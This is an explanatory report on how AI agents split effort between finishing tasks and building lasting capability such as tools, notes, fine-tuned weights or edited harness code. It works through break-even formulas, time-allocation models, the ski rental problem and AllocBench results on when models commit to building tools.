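# How AI agents split effort between solving the task and improving their own capability

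## What counts as an agent improving its own capability

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking an action and receiving the result before it continues. It can put effort into the current task or into becoming better at tasks, for example by writing a reusable program, keeping notes, training a smaller model to do part of its work, or rewriting its own code. Every step uses computing time and money, so effort put into one purpose is not available for the other. This split affects what agents cost to run and what they achieve. It also matters for forecasts that AI systems will speed up their own development, because those forecasts depend on such systems putting effort into improving themselves and benefiting from it.

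Suppose an agent receives 60 puzzles in sequence, with a fixed allowance of text for the whole series. In each puzzle, people stand in a circle, every third, fifth or seventh person is removed until one is left, and the agent must say where the survivor stood. The agent can work through each circle by hand, writing out who leaves at each step. Or it can write and check a short program that takes the number of people and the step size and gives the answer, then run it for every puzzle. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), which gave agents streams of 60 problems of several kinds, calls creating a reusable tool an investment, because the agent puts in a fixed amount of effort at once for savings that may come later. If there were only one puzzle, writing the program would be a roundabout way to solve it.

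### The parts of an agent

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It contains a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, largely determine what it writes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights on examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, often for one kind of work. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Using a model normally leaves its weights unchanged.

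Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context window is the amount of text a model can refer to while it writes, a kind of working memory. A model has no other memory of its own between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An agent therefore loses whatever it works out during a task when its context window empties, unless that information is stored outside the window or trained into the model's weights.

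The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the instructions, the tool interfaces and the control code. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions in the model's output, adds the results to the context and controls when the agent stops. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that updates both its weights and its harness, uses the two words interchangeably. Here, "harness" covers both.

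A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as a web search or a program that solves circle puzzles. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a job with several steps. The memory that matters for lasting improvement is information stored outside the context window, which the harness fetches when it seems relevant. A saved artifact is any tool, skill, note or piece of code that the agent made and can use later.

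In their advice on evaluating agents, Anthropic's engineers define a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. A task stream is a sequence of tasks for one agent, and the agent may carry saved artifacts from earlier tasks to later ones. The budget is the limit on tokens, actions, time or money for a single task or a whole stream.

### Four uses of effort

An agent can spend its budget on acting on the task, thinking about it, exploring the environment, or improving its own capability. Acting and thinking count as task effort because they go directly into finishing the current task.

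The line between thinking and exploring is the easier one to draw. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, take over a distinction that the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio made in 1994, between pragmatic actions, which advance a task, and epistemic actions, which improve the basis for a later choice. Their example is a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle and may bring the solution closer. Rotating the whole cube leaves the puzzle as it was but shows a hidden side. An agent that sees only one face at a time cannot work out the hidden colours by reasoning longer about the visible ones; it has to do something that brings new information in. (Their category of epistemic action is wider than exploration. It includes rearranging evidence already in hand, say by sorting the alternatives, which counts as thinking here.)

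Liu and colleagues also state the standard rule for when such an action is worth taking. Let *I* be the agent's present evidence, *I*ₑ its evidence after an exploratory action *e*, *c*(*e*) the cost of that action, and *V* the expected value of the decision the agent will then make. Exploring beats deciding at once when

E[*V*(*I*ₑ)] − *c*(*e*) > *V*(*I*).

Under this rule, the only benefit of exploration is a better decision on the current task. Improving a capability helps with other tasks, which may not have arrived yet, so an agent that applied the rule to one task at a time would ignore that benefit.

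Some designs give exploration its own budget. The Explore-then-Act method in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) places an agent in an environment for a fixed number of steps before giving it a task, and then lets it use what it found to do the task. The agent learns about its surroundings, such as which rooms connect or which files exist, but its abilities don't change. In the puzzle series, checking whether the computer can run Python is exploration, reasoning through a circle is thinking, submitting the answer is acting, and writing the program for the remaining puzzles is investment.

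### The test for a capability investment

Effort counts as capability investment when it produces a change that outlasts the task, the agent uses that change in later work, and doing so improves that work or reduces the resources it takes. Failed attempts also use resources, so an account of how agents spend their effort has to include them.

The test is close to one that Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, set for their survey of agents that write software. They describe an agent as three components: assets (its memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the harness and the way it organises work) and model weights. Running the agent on a task yields a piece of software, a record of what the agent did, and feedback such as test results. A coding agent is self-evolving, in their terms, if it meets four criteria:

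1. **Update target.** The change affects an identifiable component of the agent. Repairing a faulty program changes only the program.
2. **Update source.** The system generates the change from its own coding experience and feedback.
3. **Update reuse.** The agent retains the change and actually uses it in later execution. "Storage alone is insufficient."
4. **Capability improvement.** Reuse makes the agent more capable, reliable or efficient, as shown by comparison with the agent before the update under comparable conditions.

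In the three-part test, persistence corresponds to the update target and the retention half of the reuse criterion, and "better or cheaper" corresponds to capability improvement. The test has no counterpart to the criterion about the source of the update. For a question about budgets, what the effort achieves matters more than where the idea came from. An agent that reads the description of the 60 puzzles and writes its program before attempting any of them has learned nothing from experience, but it has clearly put effort into improving its own capability.

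The improvement criterion is the hardest to meet, and Zhou and colleagues give it a precise form. Let *A* be the agent before the change and *A*′ the agent after it, *q* a task from the range where the change should help, *B* a common budget, and *s* a score. The expected gain is

Δ*J* = E[*s*(*A*′, *q*; *B*) − *s*(*A*, *q*; *B*)],

an average over tasks and over the randomness of the agent's runs. The tasks should be held-out tasks, meaning ones the agent did not learn from; otherwise familiarity with the test can pass for improvement. Use by itself settles little, because a note may repeat what the agent could already see, and a skill may recommend a step it would have taken anyway. Even a change that clearly alters what the agent does can leave the gain at zero or below. The formula also leaves out what the agent spent on producing the change, which is why a positive gain does not yet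 mean that the investment repaid its cost.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies "self-improvement" to any system that helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs, so a model that redrafts an essay qualifies. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to commit an update to its weights or its harness. The narrower definition suits this report better because, under the wider one, nearly any careful work on a task would count as self-improvement, and there would be no division of effort to study.

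### Hard cases

A coding agent usually reads a codebase before it edits anything. This reading is exploration, and if the context window is cleared afterwards, the agent has to repeat it for the next task in the same codebase. If the agent writes down where the important functions are, it is trying to invest in its own capability, and the investment succeeds if the notes help with the next task.

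Notes of this kind often fail to improve later work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports tests of context files, which are standing notes about a code repository that an agent reads when it starts work. The four coding agents generally followed the files' instructions, which led them to test more and explore more broadly. The files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The model-written notes therefore persisted and were used without making later work better or cheaper. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar failure in CTIM-Rover, a system that gave an existing coding agent memories from earlier tasks. It did no better than the agent without them, probably because some of the memories were distracting.

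If an agent writes a script to rename 400 files and runs it once, the script is part of solving the task, even though it may save a great deal of effort there. Leaving the script on the disk does not make it an investment, because it must also be used again later.

Test suites are harder to classify. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether software behaves as intended. It usually belongs to the product the agent delivers, so it looks like task output on the survey's first criterion. Yet if the agent's next ten tasks concern the same software, the suite will catch mistakes in all ten. The survey is not strict about location either. It counts Libra, a method that writes navigation catalogues into a code repository, as a change to the agent's context, although other agents can read the same catalogues. It seems most reasonable to classify a suite by what it does for later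 work and ignore where it is stored. Writing tests counts as improving the agent's own capability when nobody asked for them and later tasks will return to the same code. If the user asked for the tests, writing them is part of the task, and any later benefit is a by-product.

A longer chain of reasoning can improve an answer considerably. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Snell and others in which extra computation for revising and searching for answers helped more than a larger model. But Chen and colleagues also rank improvements by how long they last, and refined outputs rank lowest because they disappear when the episode ends. Updates to the weights during use last for a session, while changes to the harness or to skills accumulate. An agent that reasons at length about one circle puzzle must repeat that reasoning on the next. If it condenses the reasoning into a rule and saves the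 rule, or trains on it, that further step counts as improving its own capability.

In several of these cases, the classification depended on what happened afterwards. The command that writes a file looks the same in an agent's log whether the file serves one task or fifty, and Liu and colleagues make a similar point about exploration, that an action's purpose can't be seen from the action alone. The classification also depends on whether reuse within a single task is enough. Live-SWE-agent, another system in the coding survey, builds small utilities for searching and editing while it repairs a software fault, and reuses them mainly in later steps of the same repair. This can count as improvement under Zhou and colleagues' criteria, which accept reuse within a task. A stricter standard would treat the utilities as task effort unless they survive into the next repair. That standard better fits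 a claim that the agent has improved, because an agent that loses its tools after each repair starts the next one no more capable than before. If the same agent had a stream of similar faults to repair and somewhere to keep its files, building the utilities would count as improving its capability under the stricter standard too.

### What an investment can change

The simplest way for an agent to improve its own capability is to change what enters its context window. In a series of puzzles, for example, worked examples from the first few can help with later ones as long as they stay in the window. Changes to the standing instructions last longer because the harness uses those instructions to build each new context. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by what they modify. One of these methods, GEPA, proposes new instructions based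 on records from earlier runs and evaluates them before keeping any.

The next category is saved artifacts, such as the circle program. ReasoningBank, from the same classification, stores strategies extracted from both successful and failed attempts so that the agent can retrieve them for similar tasks. Ren and colleagues write that such changes are usually quick to make and easy to undo, while changes to the weights are slower but more stable and can improve performance across varied tasks.

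An agent changes weights when it produces training material and fine-tunes a model on it. In SEAL, the model writes its own training material, the system updates the model's weights, and the updated model's performance serves as the reward for writing better material next time. An agent can also change the weights of a separate helper model, a smaller or specialised model that takes over part of the work.

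The final category is the agent's own code, meaning the program that calls the model, runs the tools and controls the loop. It comes last because it can contain the procedure by which the agent makes and accepts changes. If the categories were ordered by how hard changes are to reverse, code would come before weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, by Zhou and colleagues, ranks weights as the deepest target because a lesson stored in them can affect many decisions and is hard to trace or remove. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a coding agent's program and keeps versions that it has evaluated. Hyperagents also allows edits to the component that proposes improvements, so one improvement can change how the agent makes the next, which is the defining feature of recursive self-improvement.

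## How many uses and how much time an improvement needs to pay off

A tool that saves effort on every later task still leaves the agent worse off if too few tasks follow to make up for the effort of building it. For a single tool, a short formula gives the number of uses needed to break even. If the agent can keep extending an improvement, such as by repeatedly editing its own instructions, it must also decide when to stop improving and start producing.

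### The break-even number

Let *F* be the cost of building a tool, *c*₀ the cost of doing one task by hand and *c*₁ the cost of doing it with the tool. Over *n* tasks, working by hand costs *nc*₀, and building the tool first costs *F* + *nc*₁. The two totals are equal at the break-even number,

*n*\* = *F* / (*c*₀ − *c*₁).

Suppose an agent needs 40,000 tokens to write and check a program, and a task takes 8,000 tokens by hand but 1,500 with the program. Each use saves 6,500 tokens, so the total savings exceed the original 40,000 tokens on the seventh use (40,000 / 6,500 is about 6.2).

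Suppose the program fails one time in five, and the agent notices and redoes the work by hand. Each use then takes an average of 1,500 + 0.2 × 8,000 = 3,100 tokens, so the saving drops to 4,900 and the program needs nine uses to break even. A tool that works with probability *p* saves an average of *pc*₀ − *c*₁ tokens per use, so this one would have to work more than about 19% of the time to save any. *F* should also include the tokens used in failed attempts to build the program. If each attempt takes 40,000 tokens and only half produce a working program, the agent uses an expected 80,000 tokens to get one, and it needs 13 uses to break even even if the finished program never fails.

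*ToolSmith* (2026) describes a system that writes tools for search agents, and reports such costs in unusual detail. The system made 455 calls to generate code and ended with 264 verified tools, for a total of $41.44, or about 16 cents a tool. Most of that money went on text the model wrote, which cost eight times as much per token as text it read. The break-even number in money therefore depends on the kind of token. If all 40,000 building tokens in the invented example were written text and all the savings were on text the model reads, that number would be 50 instead of seven. Keeping the tools also uses tokens, because descriptions of the ten tools that the system selects for each query add about 2,000 tokens to every turn, whether or not the agent uses any of them.

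Break-even numbers measured on real systems are mostly higher than seven. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) used a second agent to turn records of an agent's successful runs on everyday tasks, such as moving an alarm, into fixed workflows that call a model only where a step needs judgment. The workflows solved every held-out instance at 1/98 of the agent's cost per run. They took three to five minutes to produce and repaid their cost after 31 to 50 executions. Because running a workflow already costs almost nothing, those break-even numbers would fall substantially only if workflows became cheaper to build.

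Simpler artifacts need fewer uses to pay off. *AgentProofBench* (2026) studies verifiers, programs that check whether a web agent has done its task, and compares their cost with that of having a model judge each case afresh. The median break-even was 12 assessments with one model and 10 with another, but individual verifiers needed from 2 to 36.

The result also depends on what the agent would otherwise do. In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), an agent tries out its tools in advance and stores what they return, at a one-time cost equal to roughly 47 to 61 ordinary task runs. Projections from the measured costs show this preparation becoming cheaper than one rival method from the 15th task and cheaper than another within 100 tasks. Neither comparison is with an agent that does no preparation, which is the alternative most users have. When an improvement mainly raises the success rate, the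 formula can't produce a number unless each extra success is assigned a value.

### Dividing a fixed period

Suppose an agent has *T* hours. It spends *x* hours improving itself and the rest producing, and it starts at a speed of one unit of output per hour. If every hour of improvement adds the same amount *a* to its speed, total output is

(1 + *ax*)(*T* − *x*).

Output is highest when its derivative with respect to *x*, *a*(*T* − *x*) − (1 + *ax*), equals zero. That gives *x* = (*T* − 1/*a*)/2, which is always less than half the period. With *T* = 10 hours and *a* = 0.5 per hour, the agent should spend 4 hours improving. It then works at three times its original speed for 6 hours and produces 18 units, compared with 10 if it spends no time improving.

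Speed grows exponentially if each improvement also makes the next one easier in proportion. Output is then

*e*^(*gx*) (*T* − *x*),

and the best choice is *x* = *T* − 1/*g*. With *g* = 0.5 per hour, the agent should improve for 8 of its 10 hours and produce about 109 units in the last two. However long the period, it should keep only the final 1/*g* hours for production. (Whether improvements compound in this way is also a central question in growth models of AI progress.)

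Many improvements have diminishing returns, because the agent makes the easy gains early. If speed grows as the square root of 1 + *x*, the best time to spend improving is (*T* − 2)/3, or 2 hours 40 minutes out of ten hours. Speed may also have a ceiling, such as double its starting value. In all four cases below, improvement initially raises speed at a rate of 0.5 per hour.

| Returns to improvement | Speed after *x* hours | Best improving time out of 10 hours | Output in 10 hours | Best improving time out of 100 hours |
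|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at double speed | 2 − *e*^(−0.5*x*) | 1.9 hours | 13 | 6.3 hours |
| Square root | √(1 + *x*) | 2.7 hours | 14 | 32.7 hours |
| Linear | 1 + 0.5*x* | 4 hours | 18 | 49 hours |
| Exponential | *e*^(0.5*x*) | 8 hours | 109 | 98 hours |

All of these answers follow from the rule that the agent should keep improving itself as long as another hour would raise its speed by a larger percentage than it takes off the remaining time. Under linear returns, the agent's speed after 4 hours is 3 and is rising by 0.5 an hour, or 17%. An hour is also 17% of the 6 hours left, so the agent should stop improving then. Under exponential returns, the percentage gain never falls, so stopping becomes worthwhile only as the end of the period approaches.

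Whether to start improving depends on the initial rate. In each of the four cases, improvement is worthwhile only if the period is longer than 2 hours. When to stop depends far more on the shape of the returns than on their size. Doubling *a* in the linear case moves the best stopping point from 4 hours to 4.5, while changing the shape from linear to exponential, with the rate kept at 0.5, moves it from 4 hours to 8.

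*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies this problem for a reasoning program that divides its time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Planning makes the solving faster. One version of the problem fixes the result and minimises the total time. In the linear example, an agent that must produce 18 units as soon as possible should likewise improve for 4 hours, and it finishes after 10 hours in total.

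### Shorter horizons, obsolescence and deadlines

Economists ask the same question about people, who can spend time earning or learning. In the model of Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, a person has a stock of skill and at each moment divides it between earning money and acquiring more skill. An extra unit of skill is worth the additional earnings it will bring before retirement. With retirement at time *T*, earnings *w* per unit of skill, interest rate *r* and a rate *δ* at which skill deteriorates, its value at time *t* is

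(*w* / (*r* + *δ*)) × (1 − *e*^(−(*r* + *δ*)(*T* − *t*))).

This value falls to zero as retirement approaches, but the cost of learning does not fall with it, so the person acquires less and less new skill. The person may learn full time at first, then combine learning with work for a long period, with learning taking a falling share of their time until it reaches zero at retirement.

Ben-Porath also considers the case where learning has constant returns, so that a full-time learner's skill grows exponentially at a rate *g*. The best plan is then to learn full time until *T* + (1/*r*) ln(1 − *r*/*g*) and earn full time afterwards. As the interest rate *r* goes to zero, the switching time becomes *T* − 1/*g*, the same as for the agent with exponential returns. Ben-Porath points out that people actually mix work and learning. In the model, they do so because learning faster at any one time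 takes more resources per unit of skill. In the table, by contrast, gains shrink with the total hours already spent, and the best plan is still one block of improvement followed by one of production. An agent might face Ben-Porath's kind of diminishing returns if it can learn only so much from each batch of tasks before it needs fresh experience, in which case it would do better to alternate between improvement and production.

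A longer horizon raises investment only if it brings more use. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, tested a common inference from Ben-Porath's model, that longer lives led people to invest more in skills. The inference requires that people who live longer also work more over their lifetimes, and Hazan found that this was not true of American men born between 1840 and 1970. Similarly, if an agent runs for a year but meets a certain kind of task only twice, a tool for that task has only two uses in which to pay off.

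**Discounting** means counting later output for less than earlier output, and it shortens the learning phase. With *g* = 0.5 per hour and a discount rate of 0.1 per hour, the agent should keep the last 2.2 of its 10 hours for production, slightly more than the 2 hours it would keep without discounting. At a rate of 0.4 it should keep 4 hours, and at 0.5 or above it should skip the learning phase. A constant chance that the work will end at any moment has the same effect as a discount rate.

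**Obsolescence** enters Ben-Porath's formula the same way interest does, through the sum *r* + *δ*. For a tool, it limits the total saving however many tasks follow. Suppose the 40,000-token program has a one-in-ten chance of breaking for good after each use, for example because a website it relies on changes. It will then serve at most ten tasks on average and save at most 65,000 tokens, and the agent needs a stream of at least ten tasks, instead of seven, for the expected saving to exceed the 40,000 tokens the program took. At a one-in-five chance, the expected saving is at most 32,500 tokens, which is less than the program took, however long the stream. The production system in *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) turns recurring work that takes an agent 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per run into fixed workflows that use none, and it allows for obsolescence by sending a workflow back to the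 agent when it fails, drifts or breaks a test.

Falling model prices can also make an improvement obsolete, because each use then saves less money. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method for training an agent to keep less tool output in its context window. Training cost $2,800 and saves about 12 cents a session. *TRACER* estimates that at 1,000 sessions a day the method repays its cost in about 24 days, though this leaves out retries, maintenance and some of the extra model calls. According to *Compiled AI* (2026), the cost of running language models is falling roughly tenfold a year. If that continued and the number of sessions stayed the same, the total savings would never exceed about 160 days' worth at today's prices. *TRACER*'s method would still repay its cost, in about 26 days. An improvement that needed six months at today's prices would never repay its cost unless use grew enough to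 compensate. *Compiled AI* reports that business use is growing faster than prices are falling.

A deadline fixes *T*, and a plan that relies heavily on investment is fragile if the deadline moves. If someone cuts the time from ten hours to eight after the agent has made its plan, the agent produces 12 units instead of the planned 18 under linear returns. Under exponential returns it produces nothing, because it has spent all eight hours improving.

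### The cost of deciding

Working out the best split also takes effort. In the late 1980s, Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* developed a way for game-playing programs to account for that effort. It treats each step of reasoning as an action that takes effort. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement in the eventual decision from taking a step and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. The resulting procedure, set out in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, is to keep taking the step with the highest expected net value until no step has a positive one, and then to act. At the board game Othello, Russell's program won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about a sixtieth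 as many positions.

The same reasoning limits how long an agent should deliberate about building a tool. If eight tasks remain, the program from the earlier example would save 52,000 tokens. Suppose the agent thinks building it is equally likely to take 40,000 or 60,000 tokens. If it builds, it gains 12,000 or loses 8,000, an average gain of 2,000. If it knew beforehand how many tokens building would take, it would build only when the number was 40,000, for an average gain of 6,000. Knowing the number is therefore worth 4,000 tokens, and deliberation that uses more than that is not worthwhile. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved the general form of this limit in *Selecting Computations*. With value measured in tokens, the expected number of reasoning steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the tokens used per step. At 500 tokens a step, the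 agent should expect to take no more than eight steps.

To follow the procedure exactly, though, an agent has to estimate what each step of thinking is worth, and making that estimate also takes thinking. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a philophical paper, describes the resulting regress, in which the agent must decide what to do, how to deliberate about what to do, how to choose a way of deliberating, and so on without end. The higher problems quickly become harder to solve, while the benefit of solving them shrinks. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes a similar point about programs. It observes that choosing perfectly at one level takes a great deal of computation at the level above, but adds that some reasoning about reasoning can still do better than either extreme.

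Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to stop the regress. Jon Elster proposed deciding at some level to deliberate no further and accepting a choice that is good enough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that this assumes what it should prove, since nothing guarantees that acting without more thought will turn out well enough. It instead treats each level as a separate problem with its own best solution, which for very high levels may be to do nothing. An agent then doesn't need to solve every level before it acts.

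Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, move the choice from the agent to its designer. They ask which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment, counting the time the program itself takes. The best program may contain a crude rule, such as "write a script when at least ten similar tasks remain", if the time spent on a more refined rule would outweigh its benefit. This seems the most useful answer for language-model agents, because someone has to write the harness anyway, and one careful analysis can serve every task the agent will ever do. Horvitz and Breese similarly include the time it takes to work out the split, as a small constant in their total. A small constant is reasonable when the program only has to put a few numbers into a solved equation.

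### Deciding with rough estimates

All of this assumes that the agent knows what resources its work requires, which it usually does not. *AllocBench* notes that the resources needed to build a tool are hard to pinpoint. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues, earlier systems that turned agent runs into reusable workflows did not report the resources used for the conversion, so designers have few figures to work from.

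Agents are also poor at predicting how many tokens and how much time a task will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models from 2025 repair faults in real software, four times per fault, and asked models to predict their token use beforehand. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated. Repeated runs on the same fault could differ by a factor of 30, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that models did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take them longer, when the pairs were designed so that the harder-looking task was not reliably the longer one. A harness can supply a clock and a token counter, but these measure time and tokens only as the agent uses them.

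Estimation errors affect the break-even number less than those results suggest. The formula is a ratio, so an agent that underestimates every token count by the same factor still gets the right answer. Large errors also matter little when the number of tasks is far from the threshold. With 60 similar puzzles to solve, the invented program would save 390,000 tokens, enough to justify building it even if that took nine times as many tokens as estimated. Near the threshold, mistakes are more likely but waste few tokens. Building the program for only six uses would lose 1,000. The estimates matter most for tools that save only a little per use. If the program turned out to use 3,000 tokens per run instead of 1,500, it would need eight uses instead of seven to break even. At 7,000 tokens, it would need 40.

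The objection is stronger against the choice of how long to keep improving. If an agent expects exponential returns and improves for 8 of its 10 hours, but the returns are linear, it will produce 10 units, the same as with no improvement. If the returns follow the square root, it will produce 6. The opposite mistake also loses output. If the returns are exponential, an agent that expects linear returns and stops improving after 4 hours will produce 44 units, when improving for 8 hours would have produced 109.

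An agent can avoid much of this by measuring its gains instead of forecasting the curve. After each hour of improvement, it can compare the proportional increase in its speed with the share of the remaining time that another hour would take, and stop when the increase is smaller. This works when proportional gains hold steady or shrink, but not when the gain arrives only at the end, as with a program that saves no time until it is complete. Hay and colleagues prove a related result about reasoning, that a policy that values each step as if it were the last tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several steps. When the gain comes only after several steps, the agent has to estimate the value of the whole improvement, including how many later tasks will use it. That number is often the hardest to know because it depends on what other people will ask for.

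## Building a tool before knowing whether the task will recur

An agent that doesn't know how often a task will recur can still limit what it loses by guessing wrong. Computer scientists study the choice between building a tool and working without one as the ski rental problem. A skier can rent skis for *R* a day or buy them for *B*, but doesn't know how many days they will ski. Buying on the first day wastes money if they never ski again, while renting every time costs far more than buying if they ski often enough.

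### Rent or buy

A simple rule does reasonably well however long the skiing lasts. The skier rents until one more day's rent would bring the total to the price of the skis, then buys them that day instead. Weinberg (2022), in *Online Algorithms*, proves this by comparing the rule with the cheapest plan for someone who knew the number of days, *D*, in advance. That person would pay *DR* or *B*, whichever is less. If the skis cost as much as *k* days' rent, so that *B* = *kR*, a skier following the rule rents for *k* − 1 days and buys on day *k*.

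- If *D* is less than *k*, the skier only ever rents and pays *DR*, the same as the cheapest plan.
- If *D* is *k* or more, the skier pays (*k* − 1)*R* in rent and then *B* for the skis, which comes to 2*B* − *R*. The cheapest plan costs *B*.

The rule therefore never costs more than 2 − *R*/*B* times the optimum. For skis that cost ten days' rent, that is 1.9 times.

No other fixed rule has a better guarantee. Every fixed rule amounts to renting for some number of days *T* and buying on the next, and the worst case is that the skier uses the purchased skis only once, for a total of *TR* + *B*. If the skier bought before day *k*, renting throughout was cheapest, and the ratio is 1 + (*B* − *R*)/((*T* + 1)*R*), which is higher the earlier the skier buys. If the skier bought after day *k*, the rent alone was at least *B*, so the ratio is at least 2. Choosing the day at random helps, because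 no single season length is then the worst case for every day the skier might choose. Karlin, Manasse and McGeoch showed in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* that this can lower the ratio of expected cost to optimal cost to nearly *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58.

For an agent, renting means doing the task by hand and buying means building a tool. A tool usually uses some tokens each time it runs, so only the saving per use counts as rent. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) studies this version of the problem and looks for randomized rules that also limit the chance of a very large loss. The program in the earlier example takes 40,000 tokens to build and cuts a task from 8,000 tokens to 1,500. Under the rule, the agent does six tasks by hand and builds the program for the seventh. If no eighth task comes, it has used 89,500 tokens, whereas building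 at the start would have used 50,500. The total is 1.77 times the optimum, the worst ratio the rule can produce with these numbers.

### Using what the agent knows about recurrence

The guarantee is meant for an agent that knows nothing about what is coming. An agent that knows something can usually do better, though it may still have to wait before buying. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example in which skis cost three days' rent, and the skier will go once with probability 80% and five times with probability 20%. Measured in days' rent, buying at once costs 3 and never buying costs 1.8 on average. Renting on the first day and buying on the second costs the least, 1.6 on average, because a skier who goes a second time will go five times. A skier who had only a forecast of the average number of days, 1.8, would have decided never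 to buy.

*Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) proposes a rule that updates the odds each day and buys as soon as the price is no more than the expected remaining rent. The rule gives the right answer in Kim and Fan's example, but it can buy too early because it compares buying now with never buying and ignores the option of waiting a day. If one day and ten days were equally likely, the expected rent would be 5.5, so the rule would buy immediately for 3. Renting on the first day and buying only if there was a second would cost 2.5 on average.

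The odds may also be wrong. Kim and Fan propose following the forecast only within limits. If skis cost ten days' rent, for instance, the skier might buy no earlier than day 5 and no later than day 20, whatever the forecast. In the worst case the skier spends 2.9 times the optimum, compared with 1.9 times under the simple rule, but benefits when the forecast is good. Language-model agents would probably need similar limits, because they predict their own token use badly.

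People save things for future use before they have needed them twice. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to construct a series of geometric patterns from a few shapes and operations. Participants could keep anything they had made as a helper for later patterns. In one of the two experiments, each group of four patterns shared a hidden component, so anyone who noticed the regularity could tell which parts would be useful next. The helpers people kept reflected that structure. An algorithm that keeps whatever would have shortened earlier solutions did not reproduce their choices, and neither did a language model given the same tasks. Keeping a part that already exists takes much less effort than writing and checking a program, so the comparison with agents is loose. But the study does show that building early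 can be sensible when someone has good reason to expect a second use.

### When the agent may build only a few tools

The rent-or-buy argument treats each kind of task separately. If an agent may build only three tools, a tool for one kind of task takes a place that another kind could have had. The agent gives up the benefit of the best other use of that place, which depends on tasks that have not arrived yet. The proof above assumes the agent knows what it gives up by building, so its guarantee does not carry over. A cap also gives the agent a reason to wait even when building takes no effort. Without a cap, an agent that could build tools without effort should build one for every new kind of task as soon as it appears.

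Wang and Xu built AllocBench around such a cap. Each stream contains 60 problems of eight kinds, one of them the circle puzzle, and the agent may make at most three tools. A tool earns one point for the current problem and one for every later problem of the same kind. Three kinds make up about 28% of the problems each, and the other five make up 3% each. The agent knows that there are eight kinds but not how frequent they are. The wording changes from problem to problem, so the agent has to recognise when two problems are of the same kind. Most of the problems are too laborious to solve by hand, so the agent normally misses a point when it skips one.

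Wang and Xu also kept only streams in which at least one of the first three problems was of a rare kind. An agent that builds a tool for each of the first three kinds it sees therefore always wastes at least one tool. The better policy is to wait until a kind appears a second time before building a tool for it.

The models saw the same 24 streams in four framings. In the most abstract, the problems are coloured balls, and keeping a ball also collects every later ball of that colour. In the second, the model sees the actual problems but only has to state that it claims a kind of problem. The third requires a program with each claim. Wang and Xu told the model to write correct code but awarded the points whether or not the code worked. In the fourth, the model writes scripts and runs them on later problems, and only right answers earn points. The table gives the share of each model's tools,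 or claims in the first three framings, that it committed to the first time it saw a kind of problem.

| Model | Coloured balls | Claim only | Claim with code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited for a second ball of the same colour, but almost never waited before writing a script. Difficulty recognising similar problems can't explain much of this difference, because Opus and Sol also had to recognise them in the claim-only framing, where they always waited. Three of the models changed their behaviour once a claim required code. Sol still waited in most cases then, and stopped waiting only when the scripts had to work.

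The models' written reasoning also changed. With balls, Opus passed early on because it was "still gathering information". In one of the quoted streams with scripts, it didn't mention the limit until it had one script left.

The 88% for GPT-5.4-mini is based on only about 25 scripts, because the model wrote none in 13 of the 24 streams and averaged about one per stream. Much of its trouble was that it often wrote no scripts. Haiku and Opus used nearly all of their allowance in every framing, so the framing affected only the timing of their scripts.

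AllocBench also scores each model on the points it collects, as a percentage of what it would have collected by choosing the three most frequent kinds from the start. Wang and Xu do not report this score for working scripts, where the points would depend on programming skill as well as timing. With balls, the four models scored within ten percentage points of one another, and Sol reached 78%. Sol was the only one whose score did not fall when claims required code. Haiku's first-sight share rose from 28% to 99%, but it lost only about an eighth of its points, going from 37.5 a stream to 32.7 out of a possible 49.7.

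### Was building early a mistake?

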